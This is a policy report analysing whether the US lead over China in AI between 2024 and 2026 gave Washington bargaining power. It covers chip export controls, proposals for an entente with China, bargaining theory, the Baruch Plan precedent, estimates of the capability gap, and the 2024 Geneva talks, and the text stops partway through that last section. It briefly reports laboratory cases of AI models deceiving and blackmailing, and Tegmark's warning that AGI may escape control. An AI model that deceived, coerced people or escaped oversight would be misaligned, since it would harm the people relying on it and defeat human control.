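# Whether the US lead in AI gave it bargaining power with China, 2024 to 2026

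## The strategy and the negotiation it promised

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, and since 2022 successive US administrations have tried to keep the American ones ahead. Between 2024 and 2026, some advocates justified that effort by arguing that a large enough lead would end in a negotiation. Once China could no longer catch up, they argued, it would accept limits on advanced AI, or some wider settlement, in exchange for security and a share of the benefits. By early December 2026 the two governments had opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, but they had no known agreement to limit or inspect either side's most advanced systems. The question is whether the lead gave Washington any bargaining power, and whether anyone seriously tried to use it.

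The promise of a negotiation mattered because people worried about AI safety had warned for years against racing, and a race that ends in a settlement is easier to defend to them than an open-ended one. If no settlement comes, supporters of staying ahead will have to justify it on other grounds.

In this report, a lead is the time by which the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, so any claim about a lead should give its length in months and how that was measured. Leverage is the ability to get a concession the other side would otherwise refuse, by changing what that side gains from agreeing or loses from refusing. A lead does not necessarily provide leverage. The promise counts as kept if the lead helped to produce a safety bargain, meaning an agreement in which each government accepts a specified limit, test or inspection of advanced AI in return for something from the other.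 A dialogue or a shared statement does not qualify as a safety bargain.

### Chips

The United States tries to keep its lead mainly through export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced chips, chipmaking machines or related software to China. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, gave the official rationale in September 2022, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. The first broad controls on AI chips followed a month later.

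If export controls work, it is because AI models tend to improve as developers train them with more computing power, and the best chips come from American designers and a supply chain that runs through US allies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explained the reasoning in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but hardly a hundred billion. On this view, the roughly 50,000 advanced chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly gathered did not matter much, because the controls had to stop the purchase of millions.

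The rules have changed as companies found ways around them. In 2022 the US government set a limit that combined a chip's computing power with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, responded with the H800, which kept the computing power but cut the data speed. Chinese buyers took many of them before the government closed the gap in October 2023. The H20, a weaker chip that is poor for training new models but good for running finished ones, was still legal to sell to China in early 2025. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) listed the remaining gaps: smuggling, Chinese firms' use of restricted chips in data centres abroad (the law then covered chip sales but not remote access), and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it has an interest in tight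 controls.

### The offers to China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most explicit promise of a deal in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, could run billions of automated scientists and engineers and get through decades of military research in a few years. He compared the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with better sensors and guided weapons destroyed a large Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 of its own people. He thought a lead of one to three years on superintelligence might be as decisive, and might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear forces. If he is right, a country that knows it is behind has a very bad outside option, the term in bargaining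 theory for what a party can expect without an agreement.

Aschenbrenner called it "fanciful" to expect a treaty earlier, while the race was close. He argued that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each superpower still had thousands of warheads after the cuts, so a secret crash programme would have gained a cheater little. With AI, he thought, a few months of secret work might win everything, so each side would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would fear that the other was about to.

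In Aschenbrenner's scheme, the United States offers China a deal late, "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". China would accept nonproliferation and safety norms and, by implication, give up trying to overtake the United States. In return, the United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would give it a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Washington would make the offer to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch Chinese attack on Western AI projects. Beijing would have most reason to attack when it concluded that it was going to lose, and Aschenbrenner meant the offer partly as a remedy for this. He did not say who would inspect whom, or whether American laboratories would have to follow the same rules.

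Amodei set out his version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies gains a clear, perhaps only temporary, advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition then has military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which it offers to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. The physicist Max Tegmark reproduced the key passage the same month in *The Hopium Wars*, a critique discussed below.

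In this passage Amodei wrote of "our worst adversaries" without naming China. He imagined the growing coalition slowly isolating them until they were better off taking the same bargain as everyone else. They would "give up competing with democracies" in return for all the benefits and not having to fight a superior foe. He gave no date or trigger for this, whereas Aschenbrenner imagined an offer at a recognisable turning point.

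The terms for China also differ, more than the shared talk of a deal suggests. Aschenbrenner would not have interfered with the Chinese Communist Party's rule within China. Amodei's coalition is meant to promote democracy, and he hoped that it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 and its Communist Party lost power, so it is hard to see why that prospect would persuade the Chinese party to make a deal.

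Amodei compared the incentive he proposed to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. Aschenbrenner called the same exchange, backed by American military power, the only path "that's been shown to work". But the exchange worked, to the extent it did, on countries that had no bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, kept its arsenal, and later helped write the Nonproliferation Treaty. The precedent is therefore at least as good an argument for two leading powers imposing a settlement on everyone else as for the leader imposing one on the runner-up.

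### Other uses for a lead

The same advocates increasingly relied on reasons for a lead that had nothing to do with a deal, such as gaining time. Aschenbrenner had already written that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, Amodei similarly suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead, though he admitted that this "may be futile".

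By January 2026 buying time had become Amodei's main argument. *The Adolescence of Technology* described a path in which democracies deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment and use the time gained to build powerful AI more carefully. He expected the delay to last a few years at most, after which autocracies would make their own chips. The path did not include the bargain of October 2024. Amodei wrote that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI even if every company in the democratic world stopped. Because the technology is so valuable and there is no way to enforce an agreement, he wrote, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop." He described himself as sceptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI, but made a narrow exception for biological weapons because dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks either.

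A lead can also be a way to prevail without a deal, as Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. If China got millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have advanced AI, and they might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI. Amodei did not mention offering China anything in return for concessions. He added in a note that everyone, including people in China, should have the scientific and medical benefits, and that the aim was only to prevent military dominance. This weakens the incentive to negotiate, since a government need not concede anything for benefits it will get anyway.

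The idea of bargaining returned in 2026 in a vaguer form. In its May paper, Anthropic called a lead a prerequisite for democracies to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". In the more hopeful of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States has "significant leverage" to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The company did not say what the terms would be or what either side would give up. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposed a coalition that would share chips among its members, deny them to outsiders, and require members to reject AI-powered repression. Less like-minded countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would. Failing that, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed out. This is close to the 2024 plan, in that the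 coalition would try to prevail if the other side did not want the bargain. Amodei returned to the subject in another essay that September.

The advocates' theories had overlapped from the start. In January 2026 the advocates changed how much weight they gave each theory, but they did not replace one with another. The change matters because the uses compete with one another.

The United States could slow down to take more care without China's agreement, but doing so would use up its lead. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 model came close to US models that were seven to ten months older. If that was the lead, six months of extra care would leave one to four months. In May 2026 Anthropic put US models "at least several months" ahead and called such estimates uncertain. Advocates of the strategy wanted a much longer lead. Aschenbrenner considered two years healthy and two months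 no margin at all, and Anthropic hoped to lock in 12 to 24 months. These figures are rough because they compare released models and come from people with a stake in the answer. Still, by the advocates' own numbers, the United States did not yet have the lead that the promised negotiation depended on.

Prevailing also requires nothing from China, and it gives the leader a reason not to stop and make an offer. Bargaining is the most demanding of the three, because the other side has to believe in the lead and the leader has to be willing to give something up for a concession. Chips are the most obvious thing to trade, but Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he would refuse to sell them to China even if powerful AI were much further away. Such a ban may be a sound way to hold a lead, but Beijing has no reason to make concessions if none would lift it.

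### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark, who runs a research group at MIT, argued that the entente strategy fails before it reaches the negotiation. If the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He also argued that companies are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) than anyone is to knowing how to control it. AGI is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The first country to build it would therefore have a system that nobody controls rather than a weapon.

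Tegmark used game theory to distinguish an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. Amodei's stick is military superiority, but a government that shared Tegmark's view would see American AGI as a disaster for both countries rather than a source of superiority. It might still want an agreement, but one that stopped both sides.

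Most of the argument depends on the claim about control. Tegmark supported it with his own group's work on AI safety since 2017, the small share of resources that companies devote to the problem, and a challenge to his readers to produce an actual plan for aligning or controlling AGI. His claim is an informed judgement, but he did not prove it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei listed cases of deception and blackmail by AI models in laboratory tests and called misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, a real risk "with a measurable probability". But he rejected the claim that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, so he and Tegmark disagree about a probability that neither can calculate.

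Tegmark's alternative also ends in cooperation with China, but by another route. Each country would adopt binding safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as each already has for drugs and aircraft. Work on controllable "tool AI" would continue at full speed, while AGI would wait until its developers could give quantitative guarantees of safety. Washington and Beijing would then have reason to harmonise their rules and press other countries to adopt them. This plan requires both governments to believe that uncontrolled AGI would hurt them, but neither needs to be ahead.

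Amodei gave the entente side's best reply in the ChinaTalk interview, when Schneider asked how someone who had warned about racing came to support export controls. He said that two adversarial states would compete over the technology by default, whatever anyone in the United States preferred. One law can bind all American companies, so each can slow down knowing that the others must too, but no such law binds Washington and Beijing. If the two are closely matched, neither can risk being cautious, so only a lead makes caution possible. He thought a truly convincing demonstration that AI was an imminent danger to civilisation might change this, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing that evidence was their "number one task". Without it, he guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, which he said was still worth having.

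Amodei and Tegmark both expect China to race if the United States does. They disagree about what China would do if the United States held back, which nobody had tried as of 2024. If Amodei is right, the restraint Tegmark proposes would only hand China the lead.

The reply still has two weak points. First, it depends on waiting for evidence of danger. A reader of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong review of Amodei's 2026 essay, asked what evidence would make China stop and how Amodei could find it. If the clearest proof comes only from systems that are already dangerous, it may arrive too late to be useful. Second, a lead improves safety only if somebody uses it for that purpose. Otherwise, the winner just finishes the race sooner, and American companies are racing one another as well as China. Amodei proposed a common legal framework for the companies, but in January 2026 he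 conceded that US policymakers had largely rejected even the modest measures his company favoured. In June he was still asking for a law that would let the government block the release of dangerous models.

### What Washington adopted

These were the views of a few influential individuals and one company. The US government's public strategy documents of 2024 and 2025 set the goal of leading in AI but do not include the offer.

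President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI came closest to diplomacy with rivals. It made leading the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI a national objective, and it directed the State Department to draft a strategy for international AI norms that would include guidance on engaging with competitors. It set no terms for a bargain with them. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, that July. The plan's international section called for selling American AI systems to allies, enforcing the chip controls more strictly, and countering Chinese influence in the bodies that set AI rules.

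The Action Plan does overlap with the entente strategy in one respect. Supplying friendly countries with American AI looks like the early stage of Amodei's coalition, in which more countries share the benefits. But the plan has no equivalent of the last stage, in which the adversary gets the same bargain. The motives also differed. Anthropic praised the plan's focus on exporting what the administration called "the American AI technology stack", but in January 2026 Amodei complained that people were using the idea of spreading that stack worldwide to justify selling chips to China. He compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

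*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical commentary in the Cairo Review, describes a view common among US policymakers and think tanks that the contest is zero-sum and whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. The strategy documents fit that view, and using a lead to win outright requires no deal with China. But published strategies are weak evidence of what a government would accept in a negotiation. An administration that meant to trade part of its lead would have good reason not to publish its terms in advance, and the 2024 memorandum had a classified annex. What American officials offered and asked for when they met their Chinese counterparts is better evidence.

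## When a technological lead gives bargaining power

A US lead could affect those meetings only by changing what China expected to get without an agreement. China's alternative was to keep racing, and the value of doing so depended on how likely it was to catch up, what it would gain by catching up and what the attempt would cost. If racing still looked better than the American offer, Beijing had no reason to sign, however far behind it was.

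For the lead to give the US bargaining power, China has to expect it to last. This point was central to Chris McGuire's case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 Beijing summit. McGuire, who had led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, argued that no effective safety agreement was attainable while China thought it could catch up and did not fear reprisal for cheating. He put the gap at eight months and thought Beijing believed it could close it. He also thought much tighter chip controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, because China depended on American computing power. He expected China to produce about 2% as much computing power as US firms in 2026, but he gave no calculation converting computing power into months of lead.

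To give bargaining power, a lead must also harm the other side, and a better American model does China no harm until somebody uses it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a podcast interview from June 2026, the writer Sebastian Mallaby argued that companies and armed forces will adopt frontier models slowly, because they have to settle who is liable for mistakes, work out how to supervise the systems and build data centres to run them. He had toured Chinese companies that March and found them intent on applications. If he is right, a lead of a few months does China little harm. People who expect AI to take over AI research disagree, because they think even a small lead could then grow until nobody can catch up.

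Washington must also be able to do something with the lead that it would not do anyway. An unconditional ban on chip sales, such as Amodei favoured, gives no bargaining power because it would apply whatever China did. A threat to attack is hard to believe when both countries have nuclear weapons. Offers are easier to believe, and the obvious one is to relax export controls in return for a limit on AI. Negotiators call this issue linkage, which means making a concession on one subject depend on a concession on another.

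Mallaby would consider that trade. He worries less about the balance between the two governments than about criminals and terrorists obtaining open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the trained parameters. He would give up some of the chip restrictions for a joint agreement to stop dangerous models from spreading. McGuire would not consider the trade. He wanted any dialogue to cover only safety and exclude export controls, which Washington would tighten in the meantime. Under his plan, China's reward would be a limit on American AI, which Beijing would come to want once it was frightened.

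### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Even a good offer can fail if China doubts that the United States will keep its word. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is destructive and both sides would do better to settle on roughly the terms it would produce. He found two explanations that hold even for rational leaders. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer, because no higher authority will enforce it.

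The commitment problem is worst when power is shifting. A side that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but it will then gain by breaking the promise, and the other side knows this in advance. A similar problem arises when the thing being negotiated is itself a source of power. Fearon cited Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use his improved position to demand more. Powell (2006) argued that Fearon's different versions of the problem share one mechanism, a shift in power so large and fast that the side about to gain cannot compensate the other in advance for what it will lose.

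Limits on advanced AI resemble those islands. If China stopped training larger models while American companies continued, it would fall further behind the longer it complied, and would be less and less able to object if the United States broke the deal. This problem is especially serious for the offers that Aschenbrenner and Amodei described. A guarantee of non-interference and a share in the benefits of superintelligence would matter most after the United States had won, when China could do nothing about a broken promise.

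If China is closing the gap, Washington also has reason to doubt that Chinese restraint would last once China caught up. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

Governments can reduce the problem by trading in small steps or by handing over things they cannot take back. Chips partly fit the second approach, because Washington cannot take them back once they are delivered, but it could still cut off the next generation. Washington has both tightened and loosened its chip rules since 2022, so Beijing has reason to wonder how long any relaxation would last.

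### An illustrative example

Some invented numbers show how these conditions interact. Suppose China values parity with the United States at 100, gets nothing if it fails to catch up, and loses 10 by racing whether or not it catches up. With a 70% chance of catching up, racing is worth 70 minus 10, or 60. If a longer American lead cuts the chance to 30%, racing is worth only 20. The United States offers a settlement worth 30 to China if Washington keeps its word, and nothing if it does not.

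| China's chance of catching up | Value of racing | Chance, in China's view, that the US keeps its word | Value of the offer | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 100% | 30 | Race |
| 30% | 20 | 100% | 30 | Accept |
| 30% | 20 | 50% | 15 | Race |

With the longer lead, China accepts a deal it would otherwise refuse, unless it doubts too strongly that the promise will hold. If racing is worth 20 to China, it accepts only when it thinks the promise is more than two-thirds likely to hold. If it puts that likelihood at only 50%, its chance of catching up has to fall below 25% before it accepts.

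The example assumes that if China lost the race, it would lose only the effort it spent. Suppose losing would also harm China by 40, because it would face a rival with military superiority. At a 30% chance of catching up, racing would then be worth minus 8. A broken promise would leave China facing the same superior rival, so if the promise had an even chance of being kept, the offer would be worth minus 5, and China would narrowly prefer to accept it. A more frightening lead makes racing less attractive, but it also makes trusting the leader more dangerous.

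The leader can also refuse a deal and keep racing, and a longer lead makes that option more valuable. Suppose the United States values staying ahead at 100 and spends 10 on racing. If China has a 70% chance of catching up, racing is worth 20 to the United States (30% of 100, minus 10). If the chance falls to 30%, racing is worth 60, so Washington will want much more in return for limits on its own laboratories.

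If a settlement can divide the 100 in any proportion, the two sides have 100 between them when they agree and 80 when they race, so the gain from agreeing is 20 in both cases. On these assumptions, a lead changes the terms of a deal but not the size of the gain that makes one possible. With the long lead, China will accept anything above 20 and the United States will concede anything below 40, so the offer of 30 falls in the middle. But if China thinks the United States is only 50% likely to keep its promise, it needs a promise of 40 to match what it gets from racing. A US government that meant to keep that promise would be left with 60, the same as it would get by racing, so China's distrust would eliminate the gain from agreeing.

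The gain from agreeing is larger when each government expects more harm from racing. If each put that harm at 30 because it feared losing control of its own AI systems, the gain would rise from 20 to 60. Tegmark's proposal relies on this effect.

Real limits on AI are harder to divide than a sum of 100, which probably makes the leader even more reluctant. McGuire expected China to have "little leverage" in the negotiations he hoped for. If he was right, it is not obvious why Washington would accept even modest limits on American AI, and without them the US would be imposing terms on China rather than striking a safety bargain.

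### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a much bigger lead than any it has had in AI, and it tried to negotiate from that position. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US representative to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting the technology under international control.

Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Baruch added the rule on the veto, but most of the plan came from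 a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had prepared for the State Department in the spring of 1946.

By the definition used here, this was an offer of a safety bargain. It included limits on both sides and inspection, and the leader would eventually have given up all its weapons. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei proposed anything so generous.

Moscow objected above all to the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and put its own programme under foreign control while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied that the system worked. The loss of the veto also mattered, because American allies had a majority on the commission and would probably have had one in the new authority. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would ban the bomb and the United States would destroy its stocks within three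 months, with enforcement left for later. Washington refused because it would have had to disarm with no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan was never carried out.

The refusal fits the example. Stalin had a good chance of catching up, because he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and his spies had obtained details of the American design. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The monopoly also hurt him less because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. Under the plan, he would have had to make his concessions first and trust the United States to disarm later. Truman was in no hurry to disarm, and told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun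 until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Historians still disagree about whether his government wanted the plan to succeed.

According to McGuire, US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Nine months later, the two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The United States still had several times as many warheads, but each side could by then do the other terrible damage, and the crisis had frightened both. McGuire thought it irresponsible to wait for a similar shock in AI and preferred to widen the US lead, although his history contains no case in which a lead alone brought an agreement. Supporters of his approach could point to the 1980s, when Soviet worry about American technology, including planned missile defences, may have helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to reach an agreement, though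 historians dispute how much it mattered.

A lead in AI differs from the atomic monopoly in several ways, some of which favour the entente strategy. A lead in bombs did not help a country build better bombs, but if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could become more decisive than the atomic monopoly was. Unlike the US and the Soviet Union in 1946, the US and China may also both have a reason to reach an agreement, because a badly controlled AI system might harm the country that built it.

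Other differences make a bargain over AI harder than one over the bomb. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb but was only months ahead in AI. Nuclear power was not yet an industry, whereas by 2026 AI was big business in both countries, so limits on AI would cost more. Inspectors could have looked for uranium mines and enormous factories. Data centres that train advanced models are also hard to hide, but a finished model is a file that people can copy.

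In 1946, the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons and made a detailed offer, but this did not persuade the Soviet Union, which expected to catch up and would have had to make its concessions first. One failed negotiation cannot settle whether a technological lead ever gives bargaining power.

### How large the AI lead was

The research group Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between US and Chinese models, measured in months. It combines many tests into one capability index. It then takes the best Chinese model on a given day and measures how long it has been since the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

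Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a statement about nuclear launch decisions in November 2024. The nearest specific estimate of the US lead at that time is from Amodei, who estimated that DeepSeek's V3, released that December, was seven to ten months behind US models. This was one executive's opinion of one model, though it fits Epoch's range.

When President Trump met Xi in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's published scores was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3. The first American model to pass that level was OpenAI's o3, which was released in mid-April and scored 146.8, so by Epoch's method the gap was about six and a half months. That estimate is less precise than it looks, because Epoch's range of error for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153, and the upper end is above the score of the best American model available on the day of the meeting. The US government's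 testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a compatible but less specific conclusion the next month. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading US ones.

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. It used a method from educational testing, treating models as students with ability θ and tasks as exam questions with difficulty δ, so that a model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). V4 Pro had about the same ability as GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier. The eight-month figure understates the gap, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 460 points above V4 Pro, which means it had roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

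The result depends heavily on which tests are used. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 44% against 78% on a private software test and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen, which makes its figure more credible. However, CAISI is part of the US government, which was competing with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted the possible bias and disputed CAISI's picture of a widening gap, because independent measures showed that the gap was roughly constant.

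In another Epoch AI series, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is only a proxy for the US lead over China, although most leading Chinese models were open-weight. An estimate of four to eight months for the US lead in May 2026 seems fair. Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi also described the lead as "mere months" in CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, though they gave no number.

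Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released the next strong Chinese model, GLM-5.2, soon afterwards, in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it comparable to an American model from December 2025, a gap of six months. In hacking ability, the closest American match was four months older than GLM-5.2.

By autumn 2026 the published measures of the gap disagreed. Bloomberg Intelligence expresses it as a percentage of performance. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), its figure had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year before falling to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that it fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released another model in September. These percentages do not convert into a lead in months. Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg's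 figure was several times higher.

Such numbers depend on the choice of tests. On 27 October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index, adding two tests, upgrading three and dropping three. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now accounted for 60% of the score. The revision widened the gap between the best model overall, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from three points to 12. Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, which would fit what CAISI found in May, or the new mix may have favoured tasks at which American models are better. In November a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the index, 19 points above Kimi's October score (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

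A government could use cyber capabilities against a rival almost at once. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, above all cybersecurity. Their main evidence was an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees wanted stronger action against Chinese models, so they had a reason to stress how good those models were. In July, by contrast, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a new Moonshot model was well below the most recent leading models. The US lead in hacking was probably around four or five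 months, and no longer than its overall lead.

All these measures compare models that testers could access. American companies may have been further ahead with systems they had not released, but a lead that Beijing cannot see gives it little reason to make concessions. None of the estimates since 2024 came near the 18 to 24 months that McGuire wanted, and some were shrinking because Chinese developers could train on the outputs of American models.

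### How China judged the gap

Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily in October 2026 that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged, and only two to three months behind since. The earlier figure is well above Epoch's estimate for the same period. If Chinese leaders believed in late 2024 that the gap was that large, Washington's bargaining position was stronger than the tests suggested. But Zhang was speaking in hindsight and may have overstated the earlier gap, since a larger one makes China's recovery more impressive.

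Other Chinese experts were more guarded. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research institute, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning, using tools and original innovation. He also said that Chinese chips run on several incompatible software systems, which slows developers down. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said that China still had to catch up in high-end chips and basic AI architecture. China Daily is state-run and its headline was about a narrowing gap, which gives these admissions some credibility.

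Overall, these experts thought China was close to the US in AI models but well behind in chips. McGuire reported that Chinese companies and officials had repeatedly called US export controls the biggest constraint on their country's AI. If so, access to chips, rather than a better model, was the most valuable thing Washington could offer. It could have bargained with chips even if Chinese models had been as good as American ones, and a lead in models would have helped it little if it had kept chips out of the negotiation.

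The private beliefs of Xi and his advisers about the gap are unknown. Public statements are a poor guide because a government that hopes to refuse an offer gains by seeming close to parity, an incentive that Fearon described. Beijing's view of arms control may matter as much as its view of the gap. McGuire, who also worked on arms control with Russia, wrote that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington helped weaken the Soviet Union. A government that believes this will trust a stronger rival's offers less as the rival's lead grows.

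### Five tests

An agreement reached while the United States was ahead did not necessarily happen because it was ahead. Five tests help to tell the difference.

1. Both sides recognised the lead. American confidence is not enough. China must have thought that it was behind and likely to stay there for long enough to matter.
2. Washington made a specific request about AI safety, such as a limit on training, a test before release or access for inspectors. A call for dialogue or for guardrails gives China very little to refuse.
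3. The United States made an offer or threat that drew on the lead. Access to advanced chips or models would qualify. Lower tariffs would not, since a country with no lead in AI could offer those too.
4. China conceded something that it would otherwise have withheld. An earlier refusal is good evidence of this. According to McGuire, Beijing had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, so its consent to one would show little.
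5. The two governments had a way to check compliance. McGuire thought any agreement impossible to verify under the conditions of 2026, and hoped that superior American AI would one day help to catch cheating.

Not every test is useful for every meeting. For example, when the two sides agreed on nothing, there was no compliance to check. The request and the offer matter most for judging the entente strategy, because without them a failure to reach a safety bargain is weak evidence of what the lead could have achieved.

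## The Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear launch, 2024

The Biden administration was the first to negotiate with China over AI. In its last 14 months, the two governments agreed to hold talks, met for one day in Geneva, and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The United States was ahead in AI throughout, but the administration was not following the entente strategy. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia drew on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, who had believed that neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic harm. They wanted to keep American advantages while avoiding war, and they saw talks as a way to reduce misunderstandings rather than as a concession to Beijing. Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge that former officials tend to describe their own work favorably, but no participant has described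 the United States offering China a settlement in return for giving up the race.

### The agreement at Woodside

In June 2023 Sullivan proposed several measures to the nuclear powers, including a requirement for "a human in the loop" in the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The United States and China had not yet held any talks on AI.

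Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Sullivan later said that he and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had prepared the proposal for the talks. The White House account did not mention nuclear weapons in connection with AI, but Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that experts expected the subject to come up because it would be easy to agree on. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called it "low-hanging fruit" and thought that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree.

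The agreement to talk is poor evidence of American leverage. If McGuire is right that Beijing had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, Xi gave up nothing by accepting one. Sullivan thought Xi and Wang sincerely believed AI required some cooperation, but expected it to develop slowly and felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

### One day in Geneva

The delegations met at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. They talked for seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Their team also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, which included officials from the ministries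 of science and industry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

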